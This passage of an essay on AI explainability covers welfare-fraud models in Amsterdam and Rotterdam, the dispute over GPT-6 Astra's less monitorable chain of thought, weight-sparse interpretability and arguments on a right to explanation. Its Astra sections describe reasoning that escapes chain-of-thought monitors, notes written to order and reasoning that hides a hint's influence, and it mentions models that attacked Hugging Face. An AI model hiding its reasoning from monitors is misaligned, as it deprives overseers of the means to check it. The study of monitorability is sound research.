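The city and the reporters both found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, not by reading the model's curves, and they could have done this just as well with a black box. European data protection law prevented the city from giving reporters individual applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals, which took cooperation and some trust. The city could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main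 findings.

A curve can show that having several addresses raises a person's score, but not whether past investigators treated people with several addresses fairly, or which groups move house most often. In the pneumonia study, doctors could recognise the asthma pattern as wrong because they knew how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma. Officials in Amsterdam had no comparable knowledge of how the number of addresses relates to a person's risk of making a mistake, so a misleading curve would have been harder to spot.

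Using an interpretable model therefore helped people discuss the design, and publishing the model and its results helped them find its faults. Neither could make up for unreliable labels and training data that was very different from the applicants' data.

### Rotterdam's black box

Rotterdam had used a far more complex model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which existing welfare recipients to re-examine. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and analyzed it. The model added up the results of 500 decision trees, each using up to nine questions. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores.

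Despite this complexity, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection, by the city's own evaluation. If a random selection of 100 people would include 20 cases of fraud, the model's selection would include 30. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell looked at its results and called it "essentially random guessing". Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model singled out certain groups, but never used that code. The city suspended the model in 2021, and has not used it since early 2022, according to the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*.

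A committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit considered what Rotterdam could have told the people it selected. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* that the most the city could say was that a certain number of decision trees had selected someone because of their age and another number because of their housing. They thought this made it practically impossible to object. With a simpler model, the city could say that it had selected people of a certain age who lived in a certain type of household, and a recipient could dispute either the facts or the use of those criteria.

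Smart Check would have come much closer to that standard. Its 15 inputs form only 105 pairs to examine for joint effects, compared with 49,455 pairs for Rotterdam's 315 inputs.

### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

A simpler model would have left many of Rotterdam's problems in place. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied the city's whole process with a method that engineers use to prevent accidents. They used public documents to map who collected the data, ran the model, chose people for re-examination and handled complaints. Then they looked for points where someone might take a harmful action, or fail to take a necessary one, and asked whether the best possible explanation of the model would help.

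| Hazard | Would explaining the model help? |
|---|---|
| The model uses poor or inappropriate data | Very little, because people have to judge which data are acceptable |
| Staff cannot understand or question its output | Yes, to some extent |
| The city does not tell people that a model selected them | No, because the city has to change its procedures |
| People hesitate to complain, or cannot make their case | Yes, to some extent |
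| Investigators keep returning to people they have already cleared | No, because the city has to limit repeat investigations |

Explanations could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards, and even those would be hard to reduce. The Delft researchers used a standard method to find changes that would have lowered a recipient's score, and some of its suggestions involved changing up to 70 inputs. They also concluded that an interpretable model would not have removed all the hazards, partly because nobody could follow 315 inputs even in a simple formula.

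Their analysis identifies ways the system could fail but does not measure how often it did. It also covers only one city, and Amsterdam's shorter list of inputs would have made explanations more useful. Still, the distinction between a model and the process around it applies to Smart Check too. Suppose an applicant was refused a benefit after the model flagged her because of several old addresses. The model's curves could explain why the city had looked at her application, but not why the first employee agreed that it needed investigating, what the investigator found, or why the third employee refused the money. To challenge the refusal, she would need the reasons and evidence from those people, just as she would if a caseworker had picked out her application without a model.

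### Whether to score applicants at all

People who agreed that explanations mattered still disagreed about whether a city should score welfare applicants. El Aazani and colleagues would allow it for re-examinations under strict conditions, including random checks alongside the model. They accepted age as an input, which Amsterdam's Participation Council had called discriminatory. De Zwart and the Participation Council rejected the whole project. Better procedures might not have won over welfare recipients either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which offering a right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

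The purpose of the score may matter more to them than its form. El Aazani and colleagues thought that profiling carried less ethical risk when a city used it to help people correct their applications rather than to look for suspects. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a model might use many of the same records and make just as many mistakes, but a wrong flag would probably lead to an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

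## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is harder to read

Amsterdam's staff could look up how much each of 15 inputs added to an applicant's score. Nobody can do that with GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, because it is a very large neural network. OpenAI instead relies heavily on the text the model writes while it works on a problem. That text reveals less with Astra than it did with its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

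### What a chain of thought shows

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do in a row. Researchers call this limit the model's depth (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). On a harder problem, the model writes out intermediate results, called its chain of thought, and uses them as input for further steps.

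Suppose a model can do ten steps in a row without writing anything down, and a problem needs 35 (both numbers are invented). The model has to write at least three intermediate results, after steps 10, 20 and 30, before it can answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why these notes are informative. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A transformer can get a result back to an earlier layer only by writing it down, so on a hard enough problem it has to write out some of its reasoning. By contrast, a SHAP explanation of a credit score plays no part in producing the score.

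A chain of thought is still an imperfect explanation. Much of the model's computation happens inside its layers and never becomes text, so the chain of thought can omit something that affected the answer. On easier problems, the model may not need to write out its reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between cases where a model must write out its reasoning and cases where it only tends to, a tendency that further training could weaken. The text could also drift from ordinary language if training rewards only correct answers, since nothing then keeps it readable.

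These notes mainly help developers, who use automated monitors to search them for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers call the ease of doing this "monitorability". Korbak and colleagues did not recommend for or against showing the notes to users. Users could report problems they found, but a company worried about its reputation might then train the model to write notes that look respectable but could be less truthful.

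### What the 2025 paper asked developers to do

About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations signed that paper. They asked developers to test how monitorable their models are, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a model's safety tests), and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer should consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture that would make reasoning unreadable, and should record the decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

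The researchers thought a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour. They warned that a firm promise to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out better safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes its recommendations on monitorability as one consideration among many.

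OpenAI researchers had already written in *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax". In that paper, the tax meant not using a training method that could improve a model but might make its notes less truthful.

### How recurrent depth works

In an ordinary transformer, each layer runs once per token. A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers again on their own output before it writes anything. Sify, citing the researcher Sebastian Raschka, presents this as an alternative to adding layers. The model does more computation with the same weights, which improves its performance for a given size.

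Looping also gives a model a second way to return results to earlier layers, without writing them as text. If looping doubled the depth of the ten-step model above to 20 steps, the model could solve the 35-step problem with one written result instead of three.

Each token takes more work, but the model may need fewer of them. This example uses invented numbers for two models of the same size. The second runs 20 of its 40 layers twice:

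| | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers stored | 40 | 40 |
| Layer runs per token | 40 | 60 |
| Tokens written to solve a problem | 1,000 | 500 |
| **Total layer runs** | **40,000** | **30,000** |

In this example, the looped model does a quarter less computation in total, and the saving comes entirely from producing half as much text for people to read.

### The dispute in September 2026

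Two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". According to Hashim, the report's source, an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, identified the technique as recurrent depth.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

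This comes close to confirming that Astra uses recurrent depth, but OpenAI's formal documents are less direct. When discussing possible causes, the system card mentions only "any architectural changes". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using the technique, and that OpenAI referred a request for more detail back to Pachocki's post. These accounts don't disclose how many layers Astra repeats or how much performance this adds, so outsiders can't calculate how much performance would be lost by keeping the reasoning readable, as they could in the emergency-department study.

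OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, lists the decrease in monitorability relative to GPT-5.6 Sol among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decrease partly to the model's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

Hashim takes Pachocki's figure as a sign that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4 could not do much in a single step. This inference is reasonable for long problems. In the invented example, doubling the depth would cut the notes for a 350-step problem from 34 to 17, which still leaves plenty to read. But a 15-step problem would go from one note to none. The number of steps is also a poor guide to how much a model achieves in each one, and better training can increase that without changing the depth.

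Some critics objected to the decision itself, however small its effect. Hashim describes their view that any weakening of monitorability was "crossing the Rubicon", because companies needed a norm against sacrificing it for performance. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the move was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

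Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about its successors. If one leading company used the technique, others would probably copy it and repeat more layers each time, until nobody could follow the reasoning. A strict rule would guard against this better than case-by-case decisions, since small losses that each look acceptable can add up to a large one. But the rule goes further than the 2025 paper, which recommended that developers weigh such a step and explain it.

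Some people in the dispute had signed that paper, including Pachocki and two of OpenAI's sharpest critics, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that the request has some official backing in Europe, because the EU's code of practice for AI developers includes filing such reports with the EU's AI Office.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a long and mostly critical commentary, also warns against exaggeration, because other companies might feel free to abandon readable reasoning if they believed OpenAI already had. It acknowledges that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth.

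### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests in more detail. Astra performed a task, and the monitor, a second model called GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, Astra was given a hint, and the monitor had to say whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to say which steps Astra had followed, or whether its output had a certain property, such as a shortcut in code.

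The score combines two rates:

score = (share of "yes" cases the monitor identifies) × (share of "no" cases it identifies)

A hypothetical monitor that correctly identifies 80% of the "yes" cases and 90% of the "no" cases scores 0.72. One that always answers "yes" scores 0 because it gets every "no" case wrong.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of text, though the gap narrowed as the text got longer. OpenAI found that most of the gap came from Astra's shorter notes, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty notes more often. The gap was especially large at medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol.

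This suggests a customer could recover some of the lost visibility by running Astra at a higher setting, though this would take more time and computing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the study that introduced most of these tests, also found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

Length was only part of the explanation, though. In one set of health questions, a hint changed the pattern of Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the hint. This gap remained even when Astra's and Sol's chains of thought were equally long. Post-hoc explanations can also leave out what influenced an answer. Astra's final answers to the same questions, however, acknowledged the hint more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the final answers would have learned more from Astra's.

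More generally, Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only its actions and answers. But it usually scored lower when the monitor saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice. Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did much better than those that could not.

OpenAI also tested how well Astra could follow instructions about the form of its notes, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can write its notes to order provides weaker evidence of how it reached an answer. For notes of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rates were:

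| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what models could do without writing any reasoning, rating tasks by how long they take people. Its results suggested that the longest tasks models could do this way had become about ten times longer. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts Astra's result on maths problems at about 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine minutes its author would have expected from the model's general ability. AISI warned that the figure might be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time for testing.

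OpenAI does not plan to offer customers a version of Astra that writes no reasoning. That avoids the least readable way of using the model, but it also stops independent researchers from checking the estimate.

### Whether the architecture was responsible

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, has also worked at OpenAI. In comments quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, he attributed the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence and ruled out architecture as the cause. OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the system card. It is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the model's greater control over its notes, but it does not say the same about the increase in what Astra can do without notes, which recurrent depth would be most likely to affect.

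*Astra is hard to monitor* expresses doubt that greater intelligence explains the whole decline in monitorability, because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested and nobody seems to have predicted it. That is a reason to look for another cause, but it does not show that the cause was looping. If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's and its ability without written reasoning rose tenfold over recent models, extra depth alone seems unlikely to explain the increase. Pachocki's figure therefore supports OpenAI's account of the cause. It also makes a limit on depth less reassuring, since a model can apparently do far more without written reasoning while its depth changes little.

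OpenAI promised in the system card not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra is to it.

### When better prediction reduces visibility

In November, OpenAI published a broader study that made the trade-off look harder to avoid. Language models first learn by predicting the next token in huge amounts of text. Developers measure how well they do this with perplexity:

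perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always 0.25, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If p rises to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 2.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without a chain of thought. One likely reason is that much of their training text leaves out the working. A web page may give a maths problem followed directly by its answer, and a model can predict that answer reliably only if its layers do the steps in between.

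The study also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. This is evidence against architecture being harmless in general, but it does not show how much architecture contributed to Astra's decline. Pachocki, a senior author of the study, had said in September that monitoring could become harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture, and the perplexity result supports that prediction.

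On December 5, draganover (2026) collected evidence of the same pattern in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The post shows a strong correlation between a model's perplexity after this first stage of training and what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. Draganover asks every leading laboratory to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Three days earlier, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported, based on pre-release tests of models, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

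An employment office that wants readable curves can choose the explainable boosting machine over XGBoost and accept a slightly lower AUC. The developer of a language model can refuse to add loops, but any improvement in prediction may still reduce the need for written reasoning. If so, ordinary progress in training would break the critics' rule against giving up visibility for performance, making the rule very hard to follow. The critics could answer that an avoidable loss is still worse than an unavoidable one, and that a developer who expects visibility to fall anyway has more reason to protect what remains.

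The evidence does not show that the decline is inevitable. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so a correlation across models may partly reflect other differences. OpenAI describes unwritten ability and control over notes as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they improve. A model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning might still do so if its training encourages it.

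*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an added stage of training meant to provide that encouragement, which rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Informativeness is measured by mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a reader would otherwise consider two answers equally likely, a chain of thought that settles the question carries one bit of information, and one that leaves the odds at 50–50 carries none.

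The researchers tried this on three models whose notes had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped with models whose notes had not deteriorated. Their method would let a developer keep the gains in prediction and use extra training to make the notes easier to monitor. But it does not guarantee a complete explanation, because notes can be informative about an answer without including everything that influenced it.

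### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has also tried the opposite approach, making the network itself easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In an ordinary ("dense") model, almost every neuron connects to many others and may take part in several unrelated jobs. A neuron with only a few connections is more likely to have one recognisable job.

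The team began with a dense network. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

To measure how readable the results were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze every other part at its average value and counted the connections that remained. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well.

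One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. When the researchers removed a circuit's few parts and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed. This is good evidence that they had found the real mechanism.

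Another circuit tracks whether a list sits inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. A test confirmed this, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. In the pneumonia study, too, a readable model revealed a fault that its black-box counterpart probably shared.

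### What readable circuits cost

Gao and colleagues plotted the trade-off as a curve, much as Bertsimas and colleagues had done for simpler models. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by paying for a bigger network.

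Making models readable this way takes a lot of extra computation. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million working weights needs a network with room for 10 billion. The training method also calculates updates for the full network before discarding most of them. Gao and colleagues call their models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think these models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

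Reading the circuits also takes work. The researchers chose three because they looked simple, and spent about a day examining each in detail. A model like Astra can do far more than close quotation marks, so people could not check everything it does at that rate.

The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) looks at single weights instead of circuits. A weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each, so understanding one circuit may not explain what the weight does elsewhere. The researchers tested a sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the small dense model Pythia-70m. They could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the dense ones. They count zeros as trivially interpretable, so the share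 of nonzero weights they could interpret is the more informative result.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, classes weight-sparse training as "interpretability-by-design". This puts the method in the same tradition as the explainable boosting machine, although weight-sparse training is much further from practical use.

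Gao and colleagues suggest a cheaper use for sparse models, which is to explain existing dense models. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one and add "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer, so that the sparse model learns to imitate the dense model's calculations. Their results are preliminary. If the method worked at a larger scale, a company could keep its more capable model and study the readable copy, but the copy would be a kind of post-hoc explanation and, like others of that kind, could give false reasons.

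## What autonomy and dignity require

OpenAI wants readable reasoning so that its staff can supervise a model. A prisoner or a loan applicant may instead object that an institution wrongs people by making serious decisions about them without giving reasons, even if most of those decisions are right. Some philosophers defend this objection by appealing to autonomy or dignity. Others reply that institutions mainly owe people accurate decisions, and that explanations matter only when they help make decisions accurate.

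### Planning under rules and contesting mistakes

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the argument from autonomy on what the paper calls informed self-advocacy. This means being able to tell decision-makers about your interests, plan your life under their rules and hold them to account for mistakes. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Courts, welfare offices, lenders and many employers have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them.
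2. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves in this way.
3. Opaque decisions threaten that ability, whether an algorithm or an official makes them.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, at a cost nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from these institutions.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because an institution could offer something cheaper, such as regular audits for discrimination. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. Every employer gave him a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have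 known what the score was supposed to measure or whether using it was wrong.

Vredenburgh mostly has general explanations in mind. To contest a decision, people need to know the rule and the reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what usually leads to the result they want, such as what helps borrowers repay. Neither requires a record of how a computer reached one particular output.

An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone earns $26,000 in 26 weeks of seasonal work and claims benefits for the other 26 weeks. They actually earn $2,000 a fortnight in season and nothing out of season, but the system assumes $1,000 a fortnight all year and may demand repayment of benefits they were entitled to. Anyone who knows the system's general method can spot this mistake without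 seeing the calculation behind their own notice.

General rules plus an appeal would therefore often be enough. Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation achieves little without a way to appeal, and adds that people need experts to help them for free. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people who got a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

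Glenn Rodríguez had to show that one wrong answer had changed his COMPAS score. General rules and a hearing were not enough for him to do that, and a published rule would have helped only if it had included the weights.

Vredenburgh would let an institution make decisions with a complex algorithm and explain it with simpler rules that roughly match it. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and think it better to face the trade-offs directly. Their objection is serious for Vredenburgh, who agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful, since people who act on them may change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals.

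Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. The right does not apply to minor decisions. If the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or handing out things people are entitled to, it must not use a procedure that gives them no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. If it is handing out benefits people compete for, rougher explanations may be acceptable as long as they leave all competitors equally well placed.

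### Consent to medical treatment

The medical argument concerns a choice that the patient makes, so it has a different structure:

1. Outside emergencies, doctors need a patient's informed consent before treatment.
2. Consent is informed only if the patient understands what matters to the choice.
3. If a doctor relies on an AI recommendation, the system's reasons for it matter to the choice.
4. A doctor who cannot explain the recommendation therefore cannot get informed consent.

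In *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare* (2025), Gerdes describes a related worry about "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows a system without understanding it and the patient then follows the doctor.

The third premise is doubtful as a general claim. Patients often agree to take a drug without knowing how it works. They mainly need to know their options, the likely benefits and harms, and how certain the doctor is. Suppose a model recommends treatment A over treatment B because patients live six years on average with A and five with B, but A causes severe nausea for most of the first year. A patient who cares more about feeling well needs to know that the model ranks treatments only by survival. The hospital can tell her this without explaining the model's weights, and a list of them would not help her work out which treatment suits her.

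Gerdes similarly concludes that a hospital may be justified in using a black box if researchers have validated it to a standard comparable to randomised trials and it comes with a useful, though incomplete, post-hoc explanation. Gerdes also defends giving patients a list of treatments ranked by AI. Comparing six treatments in pairs takes 15 comparisons, and a sick person who had to do them all might be less able to make a considered choice than one who started from a ranking. But the ranking helps patients apply their own values only if they know what it measures.

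An appeal is less useful in medicine than in welfare or credit, because nobody can undo an operation. The patient needs information about the model beforehand, and the chance to get a second opinion. Sometimes she also needs an explanation of her own result. If she has asthma and a model predicts that she can safely go home with pneumonia, she and her doctor need to know how her asthma affected the prediction, and they can't learn this from general facts about the model's accuracy.

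### Whether unexplained decisions treat people as objects

The dignity argument goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held in 1785 that people must never treat anyone merely as a means. Kant contrasted things that have a price, and so can be replaced by something of equal value, with persons, who have dignity. Applied to institutions, the argument is:

1. People are rational agents and not things for others to manage.
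2. Respecting rational agents includes giving them reasons that they can consider and answer.
3. An institution that makes a serious decision about someone without giving reasons does not do this, even if the decision is correct.
4. It therefore treats that person as an object.

Later writers supplied much of the second premise. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks courts should inform and consult people about how they establish the facts and apply the law. On this view, a hearing has value even when it doesn't change the verdict.

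European law protects some of the same things. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to a reasoned judgment and requires courts to disclose relevant documents to both sides. Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on what this means for AI that assists judges. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires the countries that join it to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. They must also take measures to give affected people enough information to contest decisions by systems that could significantly affect human rights. The EU Court linked the right to an explanation to contesting decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. None of these rules bans black-box models as such.

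Some invented cases help to test whether the moral argument does:

- A welfare officer refuses a claim without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.
- A clinic with too little vaccine explains why it will hold a lottery, and then draws names.
- A court publishes a simple sentencing formula but does not let defendants dispute how it applies to them.
- A city uses a black box to choose which files to review first. An officer who has not seen the score then decides each case and explains the decision.

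The welfare officer treats the claimant as an object without using an algorithm. The court uses a readable formula but still shows defendants little respect. The clinic cannot give anyone a personal reason for losing the lottery, but it has justified the lottery to everyone in it. The city uses an opaque model, yet each applicant gets reasons from someone who can answer for the decision. The argument is therefore mainly an objection to unaccountable decisions. It is also an objection to relying on an opaque model if the model's output effectively settles the outcome, or if an official's stated reasons are only a pretext for following a score.

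A stronger version of the argument would condemn opacity itself. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe "hermeneutic harm", which people suffer when AI affects a decision about them in ways they cannot make sense of, whether or not it makes a mistake. Human decisions can be just as hard to make sense of, since a judge's mood or upbringing may influence a sentence without appearing in the judgment. The opacity of a secret score is harder to excuse, however, because a court can replace the score with a public one but cannot hire judges whose motives are fully visible.

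The comparison with judges has led some philosophers to accept explanations that are plausible but may not match what the model did. Defendants argue with the reasons a judge states and have no access to the judge's psychology, so these philosophers think a similar standard should apply to AI. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that a discriminatory profiling system could then come with a respectable explanation. The dignity argument itself gives a reason to reject such explanations, because someone who answers a false reason is not taking part in the real decision. The decision-maker must rely on the stated reasons, though those reasons don't have to describe every calculation.

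### The case against a general right

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still not sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. London concludes that when nobody understands the underlying causes well, choosing a readable model over a more accurate one can hurt patients.

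London also draws a different lesson from the asthma error in the pneumonia study, that people should not use an accurate prediction for a decision it does not fit. London proposes testing each system on the exact task it will perform, including in trials with patients, and discouraging other uses, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

This argument works well for a thoroughly tested black box but poorly for one that has only done well on old records. Gerdes notes that, according to systematic reviews, many of the studies in which AI outperformed clinicians lacked proper validation. The argument also depends on how little doctors know about causes. Sentencing rules are different because people wrote them, so a legislature that makes previous convictions count against defendants can explain why without needing an experiment to find out.

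In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) objects to requiring an explanation just because AI made the decision. People do not have to explain every decision they make, only those that call for an explanation. Similarly, an opaque but accurate weather model wrongs nobody, though scientists might learn from an explanation. Refusing someone a loan does call for reasons, so Robbins would keep opaque machine learning out of that decision altogether. For serious decisions, this is stricter than Vredenburgh's view, which would sometimes allow a complex model with a simpler explanation.

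In "A Misdirected Principle with a Catch", Robbins argues that an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if they do know, they can write the rules by hand without machine learning. This seems too strong. A lender may know that late payments and card balances are acceptable inputs without knowing how much each should count, and a readable model can learn that from data. People can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. Researchers predicting pneumonia risk did this when they saw that one of their models treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

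Other philosophers deny that there is a general right to explanation, even for serious decisions. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider several versions of the right and conclude that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a worse way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Rarity alone is not a convincing objection, since a right of appeal may be worth giving everyone even if it changes few verdicts. The objection is stronger when explanations are expensive and an audit would catch most of the same mistakes.

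Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give people the reasons they want. People want reasons they can evaluate, and these may be impossible to extract from a system whose workings even its designers do not understand. Taylor recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. Audits of outcomes can reveal unfairness to a group, as they did in Amsterdam, but they do not tell an applicant whether the city used the wrong address. Reasons are easier to get if the institution chooses a readable model, because people can then ask its staff why they included each input.

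Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that an explanation can help people advocate for themselves only if it is true and someone else can check it. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria as they go. Choosing the most promising scientist for a post might be one such decision, while checking whether someone's income is below a fixed limit would not be. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require detailed explanations in some cases.

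Their conclusion is weaker where a readable model is about as accurate as a black box, as in much of the evidence on conventional credit records and COMPAS. An institution could then explain its decisions with little loss of accuracy, which would make it easier to meet Vredenburgh's condition that the burden be tolerable.

### Whether explanations lead to better decisions

An AI system's accuracy only partly determines the outcome, because a person usually makes the final decision and other people may correct it later. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026, *Minds and Machines*) challenges the assumption, often made by critics of a right to explanation, that a more accurate system produces better results. The paper does this without appealing to autonomy or dignity.

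People may ignore good advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked participants to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. The participants were right 53.9% of the time, no better than a group without the AI (55.5%), because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

People may trust good advice too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave AI assistance to 181 professional recruiters evaluating 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

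These experiments show that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of people's decisions, but they do not show that explanations would improve those decisions. Buijsman acknowledges that common post-hoc explanations made little or no difference in most studies. He argues that these methods failed to make the systems understandable, since participants were no better at predicting the outputs. This is a reasonable reading, but if every explanation that fails to help counts as a failed explanation, the claim that explanations improve decisions could become impossible to test.

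The better evidence comes from a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the AI's answers easier to check. People then relied less on wrong answers and did better overall. In Spatola (2024), people solved puzzles with help from a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it when it became less accurate.

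Buijsman also argues that reasons help people correct mistakes afterwards. This invented example compares two systems that each make 1,000 decisions:

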